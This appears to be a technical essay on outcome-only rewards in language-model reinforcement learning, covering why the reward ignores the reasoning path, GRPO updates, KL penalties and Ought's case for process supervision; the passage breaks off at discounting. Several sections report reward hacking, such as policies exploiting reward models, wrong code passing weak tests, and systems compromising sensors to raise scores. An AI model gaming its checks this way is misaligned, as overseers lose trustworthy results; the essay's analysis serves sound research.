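# Outcome-only rewards: what they leave open about how a result is produced, and when that becomes a proxy failure

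## What a reward on the final output leaves open

In reinforcement learning, a computer program attempts a task, a scoring rule assigns the attempt a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. In one widespread form, the score depends only on the end result, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the answer key or whether code passes its tests. How the model reached that result does not affect the score.

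This makes the score easy to compute. It also means that two models can earn the same score even if one solves the problem and the other remembers the answer.

A *policy* is a rule, here a language model, that gives the probability of each next action or token (a word or piece of a word). Given a task $x$, the policy first produces a *path* $z$ of reasoning text, calls to tools such as a search engine, and other intermediate actions. It then produces an *output* $y$, which the scoring rule grades. A *procedure* is a class of paths that use the same method, such as deriving an answer, recalling it or searching for it. Where the path stops and the output begins is partly the developer's choice. For a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands by itself, the output is usually the state of the files when the agent stops. The path includes everything the agent opened, ran, or deleted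 and restored along the way.

An *outcome-only reward* is a function $R(x, y)$ with no $z$ in it. A *process reward* also scores steps of the path. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, writes the two roughly like this:

$$R_{\text{out}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the checker accepts } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad R_{\text{proc}}(x,z,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x, z_{1:t})$$

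Here $z_{1:t}$ is the first $t$ steps of the path, and $r_t$ is the score for step $t$ given the steps before it.

Few rewards in actual use depend only on the final output. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final result and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. The tag requirement constrained the format of the reasoning, but the content of the reasoning did not affect the reward.

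### One training step

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains a model using an automatic check of its final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists such checks for several domains: symbolic verification for mathematics, unit tests for code, proof checkers for formal logic, database lookups for factual questions, and wins and losses for games.

A single step in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero went as follows. The software took 32 questions and had the current model write 16 responses to each, 512 in all. A rule-based program then extracted the final answer from each response and compared it with the known one; for programming problems it ran the code against test cases. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), converted the resulting rewards $r_1, \dots, r_{16}$ into *advantages*, which measure how each response did against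 the others for the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If four of the sixteen responses have the right answer, then, ignoring the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right response therefore has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. If all sixteen are right or all are wrong, the rewards don't differ, so the question contributes nothing. DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these training steps.

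DeepSeek's objective includes a *KL penalty*, a term that penalizes the policy for moving away from a *reference policy*, normally the model as it was before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek gave this penalty a low weight and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. The advantage applies to the response as a whole, so if a correct solution makes a false claim on its third line and abandons it on its ninth, the tokens of the false claim get the same advantage as the tokens of the step that solved the problem. Bista calls this a credit-assignment problem, because a single reward at the end of 200 tokens doesn't show which step made the difference.

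An outcome-only reward leaves more unchecked when an agent takes many steps to reach a result. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), the technical report on a scientific agent model, describes sessions in which the model writes many separate messages between tool calls and observations. Each session gets one final reward, and the training code assigns the same advantage to every eligible message the model wrote. The developers warn that this can reinforce malformed outputs, repeated tool calls and needless recovery attempts whenever the session succeeds. They therefore reduce or reverse the credit for those messages, which is a step toward process reward.

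### Why expected reward ignores the path

Training aims at high *expected* reward, the average over everything the policy might do. For a task $x$, write $\pi(z, y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy takes path $z$ and ends with output $y$. The expected reward is

$$J = \sum_{y} \sum_{z} \pi(z, y \mid x)\, R(x, y).$$

Since $R$ does not contain $z$, it can move outside the inner sum:

$$J = \sum_{y} R(x, y) \sum_{z} \pi(z, y \mid x) = \sum_{y} R(x, y)\, \pi(y \mid x).$$

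The quantity $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the marginal probability of the output, that is, the total probability of ending at $y$ by any route whatever. Now split the joint probability into two factors, $\pi(z, y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)\, \pi(z \mid y, x)$. The factor $\pi(z \mid y, x)$, which describes how the policy gets to an output when it does get there, has dropped out of $J$. Replace it with any other distribution over paths and the expected reward stays exactly where it was. (The model writes the path first and the answer afterwards, of course. The factorisation is bookkeeping that holds for any joint distribution, and implies nothing about the order of events.)

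Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, reach a companion formula from the other direction. When exactly one answer $y^*$ is correct,

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\pi(y^* \mid x, z)\big].$$

Expected reward is the probability of the right answer after a path, averaged over the paths the policy samples. A path therefore affects expected reward only through the chance that the right answer follows it. The path can still matter, because if a model gets half as many answers right when it skips its working, then skipping changes $\pi(y \mid x)$ and lowers the reward. The result is only that policies with the *same* distribution of outputs have the same expected reward.

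Take the problem 17 × 24, whose answer is 408. A model might reach it in three ways.

- It derives the answer: 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and 340 + 68 = 408.
- It recalls the answer, having met this very product in its training data, and writes some arithmetic-looking text around it.
- It makes two errors that cancel: 17 × 20 = 350, 17 × 4 = 58, and 350 + 58 = 408.

Below are three imaginary policies, with the probability that each gives to the three ways of being right and to being wrong.

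| Policy | Derives | Recalls | Errors cancel | Wrong answer | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Most people would want policy A, but the reward gives no reason to prefer it. Training on more problems breaks many ties. If policy C's errors are random slips, for example, they may cancel in 17 × 24 but will not usually cancel in 18 × 23. Other ties remain. A model that always adds ten to its first partial product and subtracts ten from its second gets every answer right, even though its working is always wrong. A model that recalls answers also ties with one that derives them on every problem whose answer it has stored, however many there are. All these ties hold on the training problems, but policies A and B may give different answers to a product that neither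 has seen.

This situation, in which policies that behave differently earn the same reward, is generally called *under-specification*. There is no unique best policy, because any policy that always outputs a right answer gets the top score, whatever path it takes. This doesn't imply that training will result in a bad procedure, or even that a bad one is as likely as a good one. Other influences on training, such as the habits the model starts with, favor some paths over others that score the same. Equal rewards are also not always a problem. Someone who only wants the product of 17 and 24 loses nothing if the model remembered the answer instead of calculating it.

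The experimental evidence fits this modest reading. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, by RLVR on 40 reasoning tasks. Before and after training, they measured how important the model's written reasoning was to its answer and whether that reasoning was sufficient for another model to infer the answer. They tested importance by cutting the reasoning off at successive points, forcing the model to answer early, and comparing the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full text. They tested sufficiency by deleting the answer from the reasoning, showing the rest to another model with and without the question, and checking whether its two guesses agreed. Importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. Both reliably rose on tasks where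 accuracy increased by more than 50 points.

In cases where the reasoning ended up both unimportant and uninformative, Yu and colleagues also retrained the model to answer directly, with no reasoning, and accuracy improved about as much as it had with reasoning. The reasoning text had come to have little effect on the distribution of outputs, so the reward had little influence on what the text contained. These are small models on puzzle-like tasks, and the text a model writes is not the same thing as the procedure it uses. Still, if the reward under-specifies the path, we would expect some paths to get better and others worse under the same kind of reward, as they did here.

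*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) takes a more hopeful view. It uses separate indicators for a correct chain of thought and a correct answer, makes the reward depend only on the answer, and argues that this reward still implicitly encourages correct reasoning. This is consistent with the algebra. If sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does, the two have different output distributions, and the reward can favour sound reasoning without inspecting it.

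### Where the worry came from

The idea that specifying a result leaves open how to achieve it is older than language models. Its best-known statement in the literature on AI risk is a story about a burning building in Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a small time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. To the user, the outcome simply happens. The user can also give different outcomes different probabilities of a reset. If heads leads to a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, the odds of a fair coin shift to 99 to 1 in favour of tails.

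The user's elderly mother is inside the burning building, and the user, who is in a wheelchair, cannot go in after her. The pump doesn't accept English, so the user holds up a photograph of the mother for the scanners to find her, and sets the reset probability to fall as she gets farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body out of the building at high speed. If the user patches the wish by ruling out futures in which the building materials scatter too widely, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each patch excludes one route, and, as Yudkowsky puts it, there are "too many possible paths through Time" to list them all.

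The device has a simple relation to the formula for expected reward. The chance of a reset depends only on the outcome, so two histories with the same outcome keep whatever odds they had relative to each other. The pump selects for distance rather than for explosions, but many of the ways for a person to get very far from a building very quickly involve an explosion.

So the story combines two separate faults. The wish ignores how the result is produced, and it also describes the result badly, since the user wanted the mother to go on living but asked for distance. A fuller description of the end state, such as alive, unhurt and not traumatised, would prevent much of the damage. Yudkowsky answers that such a description has no natural stopping point. He asks about a family dog that runs to alert a fireman and is killed by a car, a murderer who dies in the rescue, and a mother who is terminally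 ill anyway, and concludes that no wish smaller than an entire human morality is safe.

It is unclear how much this example shows about trained models. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky objects to readers who take the essay as a claim that AI systems could not understand or predict human values. He writes that the example is not about an AI, and that it illustrates how complex human values are and therefore how much one would have to get a very capable system to *want*. The thought experiment also involves no learning process. The pump can draw on any history that physics permits, while a language model relies on habits it acquired from human writing, in which people rarely rescue someone by causing a gas explosion.

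Fifteen years later, in 2022, the same concern appeared in a proposal for how to build machine-learning systems. Ought, a research organisation then developing the AI research assistant Elicit, argued that developers should supervise process rather than outcomes. It placed systems on a spectrum from *process-based* to *outcome-based*. Process-based systems divide a task in a way people can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning steps. Outcome-based systems are optimised end to end, with supervision of only the final result.

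Ought illustrates the outcome-based end of the spectrum with MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without human examples. MuZero has three neural networks whose jobs sound easy to interpret, including a "dynamics" network that looks like a model of how the game unfolds. But training tunes all three jointly for reward and for consistency with one another, so the dynamics network need not represent anything a person would recognise as the state of a game. Ought's example for the process-based end is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its deployment plan and the modules that made it up, not because they had watched many such telescopes unfold.

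Most practical systems fall somewhere between purely outcome-based and purely process-based training, and the same task can be handled at several points in that range. To answer questions, a developer can train a single network to map questions to answers, which is outcome-based. A more process-based system uses separate networks to write search queries, pull relevant extracts from the results and summarise them, each trained on human demonstrations or feedback for its own job. Between these, a developer can keep the separate steps but let the system learn whatever queries lead to highly rated final answers, as OpenAI's WebGPT did. In Ought's higher-stakes example of a business adviser, the outcome-based version learns from returns to make decisions that look good in hindsight, while the process-based version imitates decisions that look good in advance to a well-equipped human supervisor.

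Ought gives two arguments for supervising the process. The first is that outcomes are often unavailable. Nobody can train a model to forecast the effects of vaccines over several decades by waiting to see whether its forecasts were right, and the same goes for much of policy, institutional planning and AI alignment research. Feedback comes quickly when the task is to keep people engaged with videos, persuade them in short conversations, or predict what will happen in the next thirty minutes. Ought fears that if AI improves only where outcomes are easy to collect, it will get better at persuasion long before it gets better at planning.

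The other argument is that outcome measures can be gamed. Nobody can write down the long-term goal in full, so developers use stand-ins that do not fully distinguish what seems good from what is good. A sufficiently capable system under pressure to score well will raise the score by whatever means are easiest, and Ought's examples include compromising sensors and corrupting institutions. If instead every component does a job that people understand, for reasons they have examined, that pressure may not build up.

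Both arguments differ somewhat from the point about tied policies. The argument from missing outcomes concerns tasks that have no outcome reward. The argument from gaming concerns a measure that is wrong about the result, which is a step beyond one that is right about the result but doesn't measure how it was produced. Both connect to the algebra because gaming has to happen somewhere on the path to the output, and a reward on the output doesn't supervise that path.

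Both arguments also assume that long tasks can be broken into short ones that make sense by themselves, so that a person can show how to do each piece or judge whether someone has done it well. Ought itself calls this the fundamental problem. Without such pieces there is no process to supervise, and even with them, the judge of the steps becomes a measure that can be gamed. Bista warns that if a learned scorer rewards plausible-looking steps instead of valid ones, a model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Ought's description of process supervision as "safety by construction" is therefore too strong.

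Ought conceded that training end to end can almost always improve performance on any single metric, and that this soon strips the parts of their separate meanings. It hoped that advanced process-based systems would themselves reject changes that improved results but made the system harder to understand. A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research, doubted that the people running such a system would keep this rule under strong pressure to optimise for the outcome. The commenter thought modularity was more likely to survive because it saves money, since many products can share one general-purpose vision network.

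In 2022 Ought wrote that process-based systems were ahead of outcome-based ones, mainly because most software used little machine learning. For reasoning in language models, that has since largely reversed, and Yu and colleagues now call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) a standard part of training. Ought credits Jonathan Uesato and Paul Christiano with most of the ideas, and Uesato and colleagues later compared process-based and outcome-based feedback experimentally.

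### Why developers reward outcomes anyway

The plainest reason to reward only the final output is cost. Training a model by imitation requires examples of the whole process, and for many tasks few exist. Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Pipelines*, a survey of AI agents, that the internet holds plenty of questions, answers and theorems but few complete step-by-step solutions. They judge full human demonstrations prohibitively expensive, and often infeasible, for tasks like writing a research report, which involves rounds of searching and rethinking before any drafting. An answer key is cheap by comparison, and a program that checks answers against it takes very little compute. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training against unit tests, exact-match checks and similar scores, did every run in the book on one or a few graphics processors.

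The saving is large enough that researchers have tried to extend outcome-only rewards to fields where no program can check an answer, such as law or health care. Zhou and colleagues have the model write its reasoning, then append the reference answer from the dataset and use the probability the model assigns to that answer as the reward. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, this raised a small model's score from 33.3% to 46.9%, compared with 47.0% for training with a separate verifier model. Although this reward is computed from the reasoning, it is still an outcome reward in the sense that matters here, because it measures only how probable the reference answer is after that reasoning.

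A check on the output is also hard to dispute. The alternative for most purposes is a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which responses people would approve of, and it makes mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit. DeepSeek chose not to use reward models for its reasoning tasks, whether they scored outcomes or steps, because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training and because retraining them takes considerable computing power. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* counts the absence of reward-model error as the key advantage of RLVR. It names one remaining failure, in which an incorrect solution passes the check, for instance by exploiting weak test cases. But a model can also reach a correct solution in a way its developer would have forbidden, so the guide's account is complete only if the output is all anyone cares about.

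Outcome-only rewards are also attractive because developers don't have to know the best method in advance. A reward that prescribed a method might prescribe a worse one than the model would find itself. DeepSeek left the reasoning unconstrained because it hypothesized that human-defined patterns might limit what the model explored. It skipped the usual stage of imitation before reinforcement learning for the same reason. During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try alternatives, though nobody had shown it how or rewarded it for doing so.

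The same freedom also let DeepSeek-R1-Zero produce reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. The reward did not correct this, because a right answer scored the same whether the reasoning used one language or two. For the successor model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a very simple process reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. The reasoning became more readable, but performance fell slightly.

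## How training chooses among paths that earn the same reward

An outcome-only reward can give many policies the same reward, but a training run still ends with one of them. Which one depends on the model's habits from earlier training and on the arithmetic of the updates. That arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand for a model that chooses among two or three procedures.

### Credit for the whole run

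A language model writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the training objective with one advantage per response, as in DeepSeek's training, which gives an update of the form

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u_t \mid x, u_{1:t-1}),$$

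where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $u_t$ is the $t$-th token and $A$ is the advantage. A coding agent that opens four irrelevant files, then opens the right one and fixes the bug, therefore gets the same push toward all five choices.

On average, this kind of training doesn't make useless steps more frequent. If opening the irrelevant files has no effect on whether the agent succeeds, the agent does it as often in runs that fail as in runs that succeed, so the updates that make the step more likely cancel those that make it less likely. With 16 attempts per question they cancel imperfectly, so the step's frequency can drift, but training doesn't steadily increase it.

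A useless step does spread when it tends to accompany something that works. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let $h$ measure how much of some trait a response shows, for instance 1 if it contains a certain phrase and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\omega$ be the factor by which one training step multiplies the probability of that response. The average level of the trait is $\mathbb{E}[h]$ before the step and $\mathbb{E}[\omega h]$ after it. Since probabilities add up to one both times, $\mathbb{E}[\omega] = 1$, and the change in the trait is

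$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega h] - \mathbb{E}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}[h] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, h).$$

This is the Price equation without its second term, which matters only for traits measured inside the network, because an update can change how the same text scores on those traits. A trait becomes more common if the responses that show it gain probability, for whatever reason.

Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on an artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, small enough to calculate every term exactly. The reward depended on a hidden quality of the action. The trait was not part of the reward, but it rose when positively correlated with quality and fell when negatively correlated.

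They then trained a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on correctness. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in testing, and the running total of the covariances closely matched the measured change. Here, following the suggestion was itself a way to earn reward rather than a behavior that merely accompanied rewarded answers, because a suggestion that is right half the time is more accurate than a guess among four options.

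### How success rates change the mix

Suppose a model has three ways to solve a type of problem. It derives the answer in 70% of attempts, recalls it in 20%, and enumerates (lists candidate answers and tests each one) in 10%. Derivation succeeds 30% of the time, recall 90% and enumeration 60%. The developer keeps only the successful attempts and trains the model to imitate them.

Out of 100 attempts, 21 succeed by derivation, 18 by recall and 6 by enumeration. A model that imitates these 45 successes therefore derives 47% of the time, recalls 40% and enumerates 13%. If each procedure keeps its success rate and the developer repeats the selection, the share of procedure $k$ after $n$ rounds is proportional to $p_k s_k^n$, where $p_k$ is its initial share and $s_k$ is its success rate.

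| Rounds of selection | Derivation | Recall | Enumeration | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| 1 | 47% | 40% | 13% | 58% |
| 2 | 24% | 62% | 14% | 71% |
| 3 | 10% | 78% | 12% | 80% |
| 5 | 1% | 93% | 6% | 87% |

A procedure spreads if it succeeds more often than the model's current average. Enumeration's success rate stays at 60%, which is above the average for the first two rounds and below it afterward, so its share grows at first and then shrinks. Each improvement in the average raises the success rate that other procedures need in order to spread.

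Features that are more common in recalled answers spread along with recall. Suppose 80% of recalled answers and 10% of the others open with "It is well known that". One round of selection raises the share of responses with the phrase from 24% to 38%, even though the phrase never helped the model get an answer right. The Price equation gives the same 14-point increase.

Whether a second round changes the mix depends on why attempts fail. If they fail only because of the tokens the model chose, and the model can learn to reproduce whole successful responses, then every attempt succeeds after one round. All three procedures then have the same success rate, so the mix stays at 47, 40 and 13%. This is roughly what happens when a model trains repeatedly on one question and can memorize which derivation works.

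In other cases, success still depends on chance after the model has chosen its procedure. A search engine may return a useless page, or a long derivation may go wrong on new problems in ways the model can't foresee. Imitating the successes then reproduces the procedure but not the luck, so the success rates don't change, and further rounds bring recall to 93%.

Most real training falls in between, and it also makes the model better at the procedures themselves. If practice raised derivation's success rate to 95% after the first round while the other two rates stayed the same, derivation would keep its lead over recall and slowly extend it. A commenter on *Physics of RL*, a blog post that presents a toy model of reinforcement learning, calls this the "learnability" of a motivation's skill. A motivation that starts ineffective can still spread if the model improves quickly while acting on it.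 The table's prediction that recall takes over therefore depends on its assumption that success rates stay fixed.

Training also can't reinforce a procedure that never appears in its samples. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes agents in a small artificial world that must abandon a familiar action after it fails and try another. Whether they learned to switch depended on the expected number of groups of attempts containing at least one success with the new action. Below a threshold, training only strengthened the old habit. Above it, the agents learned the new action and also applied it under other rules. The experiments cover one kind of conflict and one family of algorithms, but the constraint applies to any algorithm that learns from samples.

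DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run had 10,400 steps with 512 responses each, or about 5.3 million responses. A procedure that the model used in one response per thousand and that worked 60% of the time would succeed about 3,200 times in that run. If the model used it in one response per million, it would succeed about three times, too few to count on.

### When two procedures succeed equally often

Success rates can't settle a choice between procedures that have the same one. What happens then depends on the update rule, and the simplest rule to analyze is ordinary gradient ascent on a *softmax* policy. Such a policy gives each procedure $k$ a score $\theta_k$ and chooses it with probability $p_k = e^{\theta_k} / \sum_j e^{\theta_j}$. The expected reward is $J = \sum_k p_k s_k$, and differentiating it gives

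$$\frac{d\theta_k}{dt} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_k} = p_k (s_k - J).$$

Because $\log(p_a/p_b) = \theta_a - \theta_b$, the balance between any two procedures changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_a}{p_b} = p_a (s_a - J) - p_b (s_b - J).$$

If both procedures succeed at the same rate $s$, the right-hand side becomes $(p_a - p_b)(s - J)$. As long as $s$ is above the average $J$, the more common procedure's score rises faster than the other's, though neither is better. This happens because the model tries the common procedure more often, so training raises its score more often.

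For example, suppose the model derives the answer 50% of the time, recalls it 30% of the time and guesses 20% of the time, and that derivation and recall always succeed while guessing always fails. Derivation starts out 1.7 times as common as recall. By the time gradient ascent has reduced guessing to 1%, derivation is at about 78% and recall at 21%, so derivation is 3.7 times as common. As guessing approaches zero, derivation approaches 100%, but more and more slowly.

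The effect stops once all the model's remaining procedures succeed equally often. If derivation and recall both succeed 90% of the time and the model has no other procedure, then $s = J$ and the balance between them doesn't change, even though one attempt in ten still fails. *ZeroVLN* (2026), a paper on training a vision-language model to navigate, states the general rule that the expected gradient vanishes when all responses have the same expected return.

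Frequency can even outweigh quality for a while. Suppose a model uses one procedure 60% of the time, with 60% success, and a better one 5% of the time, with 90% success, and all its other attempts fail. The average success rate is 0.405. The first procedure's score rises at a rate of 0.117 and the second's at 0.025, so the gap between them widens. The first stops gaining once the average reaches 0.6. The better procedure can then catch up, but it has further to go, and the developer may end the run before it does.

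These results belong to one update rule. The *natural gradient* measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities rather than its scores. Under that rule the factor $p_k$ drops out, leaving

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_a}{p_b} = s_a - s_b.$$

Two equally successful procedures now keep their ratio, so the model that started at 50, 30 and 20% ends at 62.5% derivation and 37.5% recall. Imitating successes, as in the earlier table, also preserves the ratio. A developer's choice of optimizer can therefore determine whether a minority procedure survives, even when the reward is the same.

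Unlike the softmax over three named procedures, a large language model has procedures that share weights, so an update to one affects the others, and the optimizers that developers use follow neither rule exactly. There is some evidence that the simple picture still applies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation of the same form for GRPO, in which a behavior gains log-weight in each batch in proportion to its frequency multiplied by its mean advantage. When the model's developers tried to predict which behaviors would spread during reinforcement learning, starting frequency was informative, but combining it with the behavior's advantage under the reward gave better predictions. They compared predicted with actual gains in reward across 318 training runs. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post by the research group Geodesic, uses the phrase "rich-get-richer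 dynamics" when analyzing how a model's starting point affects the result.

### What a KL penalty preserves

The mechanisms so far arise from the updates. A KL penalty is different, because the developer adds it on purpose to keep the policy near its reference. In the form that Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyze, the objective is to maximize

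$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the reference policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, an optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. They call this *distribution collapse* and cite cases in translation, summarization and code generation where text became repetitive or less fluent. If several responses share the top score, the reward gives no reason to prefer one over another.

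The penalty breaks these ties. The chain rule for KL divergence splits it between the output $y$ and the path $z$:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(z,y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_0(z,y \mid x)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(z \mid x,y) \,\|\, \pi_0(z \mid x,y)\big)\Big].$$

The first term on the right is the cost of changing which outputs the policy gives. The second is the cost of changing how it reaches them. An outcome-only reward pays nothing for a change of the second kind, so the best policy makes none:

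$$\pi^*(z \mid x,y) = \pi_0(z \mid x,y).$$

What remains is a choice of outputs, in which the policy weighs reward against the first term. The solution is to multiply each output's original probability by $e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescale. Putting the two factors back together gives

$$\pi^*(z,y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(z,y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

with $Z(x)$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. This is the optimum that Korbak and colleagues derive, written with the path and the output separate. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, proves that it is the only one, because the objective is strictly concave.

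So if 40% of the reference policy's right answers came from recall, 40% of the optimal policy's right answers do too. The overall mix of paths still changes, because right answers become more common and some procedures produce more of them than others. With the three procedures from before and a reward of 1 for a right answer, the optimum at $\beta = 1$ is about 60% derivation, 29% recall and 11% enumeration. At $\beta = 0.5$ it is about 53%, 35% and 12%. As $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, recall's share rises toward 40% but never passes it, and the mix approaches 47%, 40% and 13%, the same as after one round of selection.

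The penalty therefore favors the methods the reference policy already uses, whether they are good or bad. If most of the reference policy's right answers came from memory, the penalty discourages the model from deriving them instead, even when it derives them just as accurately.

The result also requires a policy that can set the probability of each whole response. An agent that uses tools can't do this, because it can decide to search the web but not what the search returns. If the agent controls only its choice of procedure, and success still depends partly on chance, it does best by choosing procedure $k$ with probability proportional to $p_k e^{s_k/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$ this gives about 1% derivation, 97% recall and 2% enumeration. The penalty no longer keeps recall at 40% of right answers, because the agent can raise its success rate only by changing procedure.

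Fan also requires that the penalty have positive weight, that rewards have an upper limit, and that the reference policy give some probability to everything the new policy does. A procedure with zero probability in the reference policy therefore has zero probability in the optimum. Fan notes that common algorithms, including GRPO, optimize objectives that only approximate this one.

Replacing the reference policy during training weakens the penalty further, because each new reference already includes the shifts that earlier training produced, and the penalty no longer applies to them. DeepSeek replaced the reference every 400 steps, which makes 26 periods in its 10,400-step run. If the model reached the optimum in each period, the factors of $e^{R/\beta}$ would multiply, and 26 periods with weight $\beta$ would have the same effect as one period with weight $\beta/26$. The actual run surely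 didn't reach each optimum, but replacing the reference still weakened the penalty.

### Staying close without a penalty

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning keeps a model near its starting point, even without a KL penalty, because it trains the model on responses the model has just sampled. This *on-policy* training shifts probability among responses the model already produces, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given examples, can pull it toward answers it would almost never have written. Their principle, RL's Razor, is that among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning is biased toward those closest to the original in KL divergence. They also report a theoretical result that, in a simplified setting, policy-gradient methods converge to the closest such policy without an explicit penalty.

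The idealized case is easy to check. Let the reward be 1 or 0, and consider only policies that always succeed. For any such policy,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid \text{success})\big) - \log \pi_0(\text{success}).$$

The last term is the same for all of these policies, so the one nearest the original is $\pi_0(\cdot \mid \text{success})$, the original policy restricted to its own successes. In the three-procedure example, this is again the mix of 47%, 40% and 13%, and its distance from the original policy is $-\ln 0.45$, or about 0.80. The argument assumes that the original policy sometimes succeeds and that the new one can move probability freely between whole responses.

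RL's Razor identifies the nearest solution but doesn't show that a given algorithm will reach it, and the equation for tied procedures gives a counterexample. If a policy starts at 50% derivation, 30% recall and 20% guessing, the nearest perfect policy is 62.5% derivation and 37.5% recall, at a distance of 0.22 from the start. Ordinary gradient ascent on the softmax scores goes past that policy toward pure derivation, at a distance of 0.69, while the natural gradient ends at the nearest policy. The principle therefore can't be a law for every form of policy gradient, although the claim that RL stays closer to the starting policy than supervised fine-tuning does may still hold very widely.

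The experiments support that weaker reading. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. At similar performance on the new task, models trained by reinforcement learning with only a success-or-failure reward kept far more of their earlier abilities than models trained on examples.

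To find out why, they built a toy task with many equally good solutions. A small network is given a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so for a 4 the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. They trained one version on examples labeled with a single arbitrary choice among the correct answers, and another with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correctness. A simple curve relating forgetting to KL divergence from the original network accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever way the network was trained. For the language models, the figure was 71%.

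They also worked out which correct labeling was nearest to the original network and trained a network on examples drawn from it. That network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. Since forgetting tracked KL divergence so closely, reinforcement learning had probably stopped near the closest solution without reaching it.

Reinforcement learning also differs from the other method by making wrong answers less likely, so a further comparison tested the effect of sampling separately. A model trained only on its own correct answers stayed about as close to the original model as one trained with GRPO, so sampling from the model itself appears to be what keeps it close. A procedure the model used often before reinforcement learning therefore has an advantage over other paths that earn the same reward, even when the developer adds no penalty for dropping it.

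### Charges for length

Some algorithms also treat long and short paths differently, although the developer's reward doesn't mention length. *Discounting* is the older case. In many reinforcement learning problems a reward now is worth more than the same reward later, so the algorithm multiplies a reward by a factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, for every step before it arrives. If each token counts as a step, a response of $T$ tokens has the effective reward

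$$\gamma^{T} R(x,y).$$

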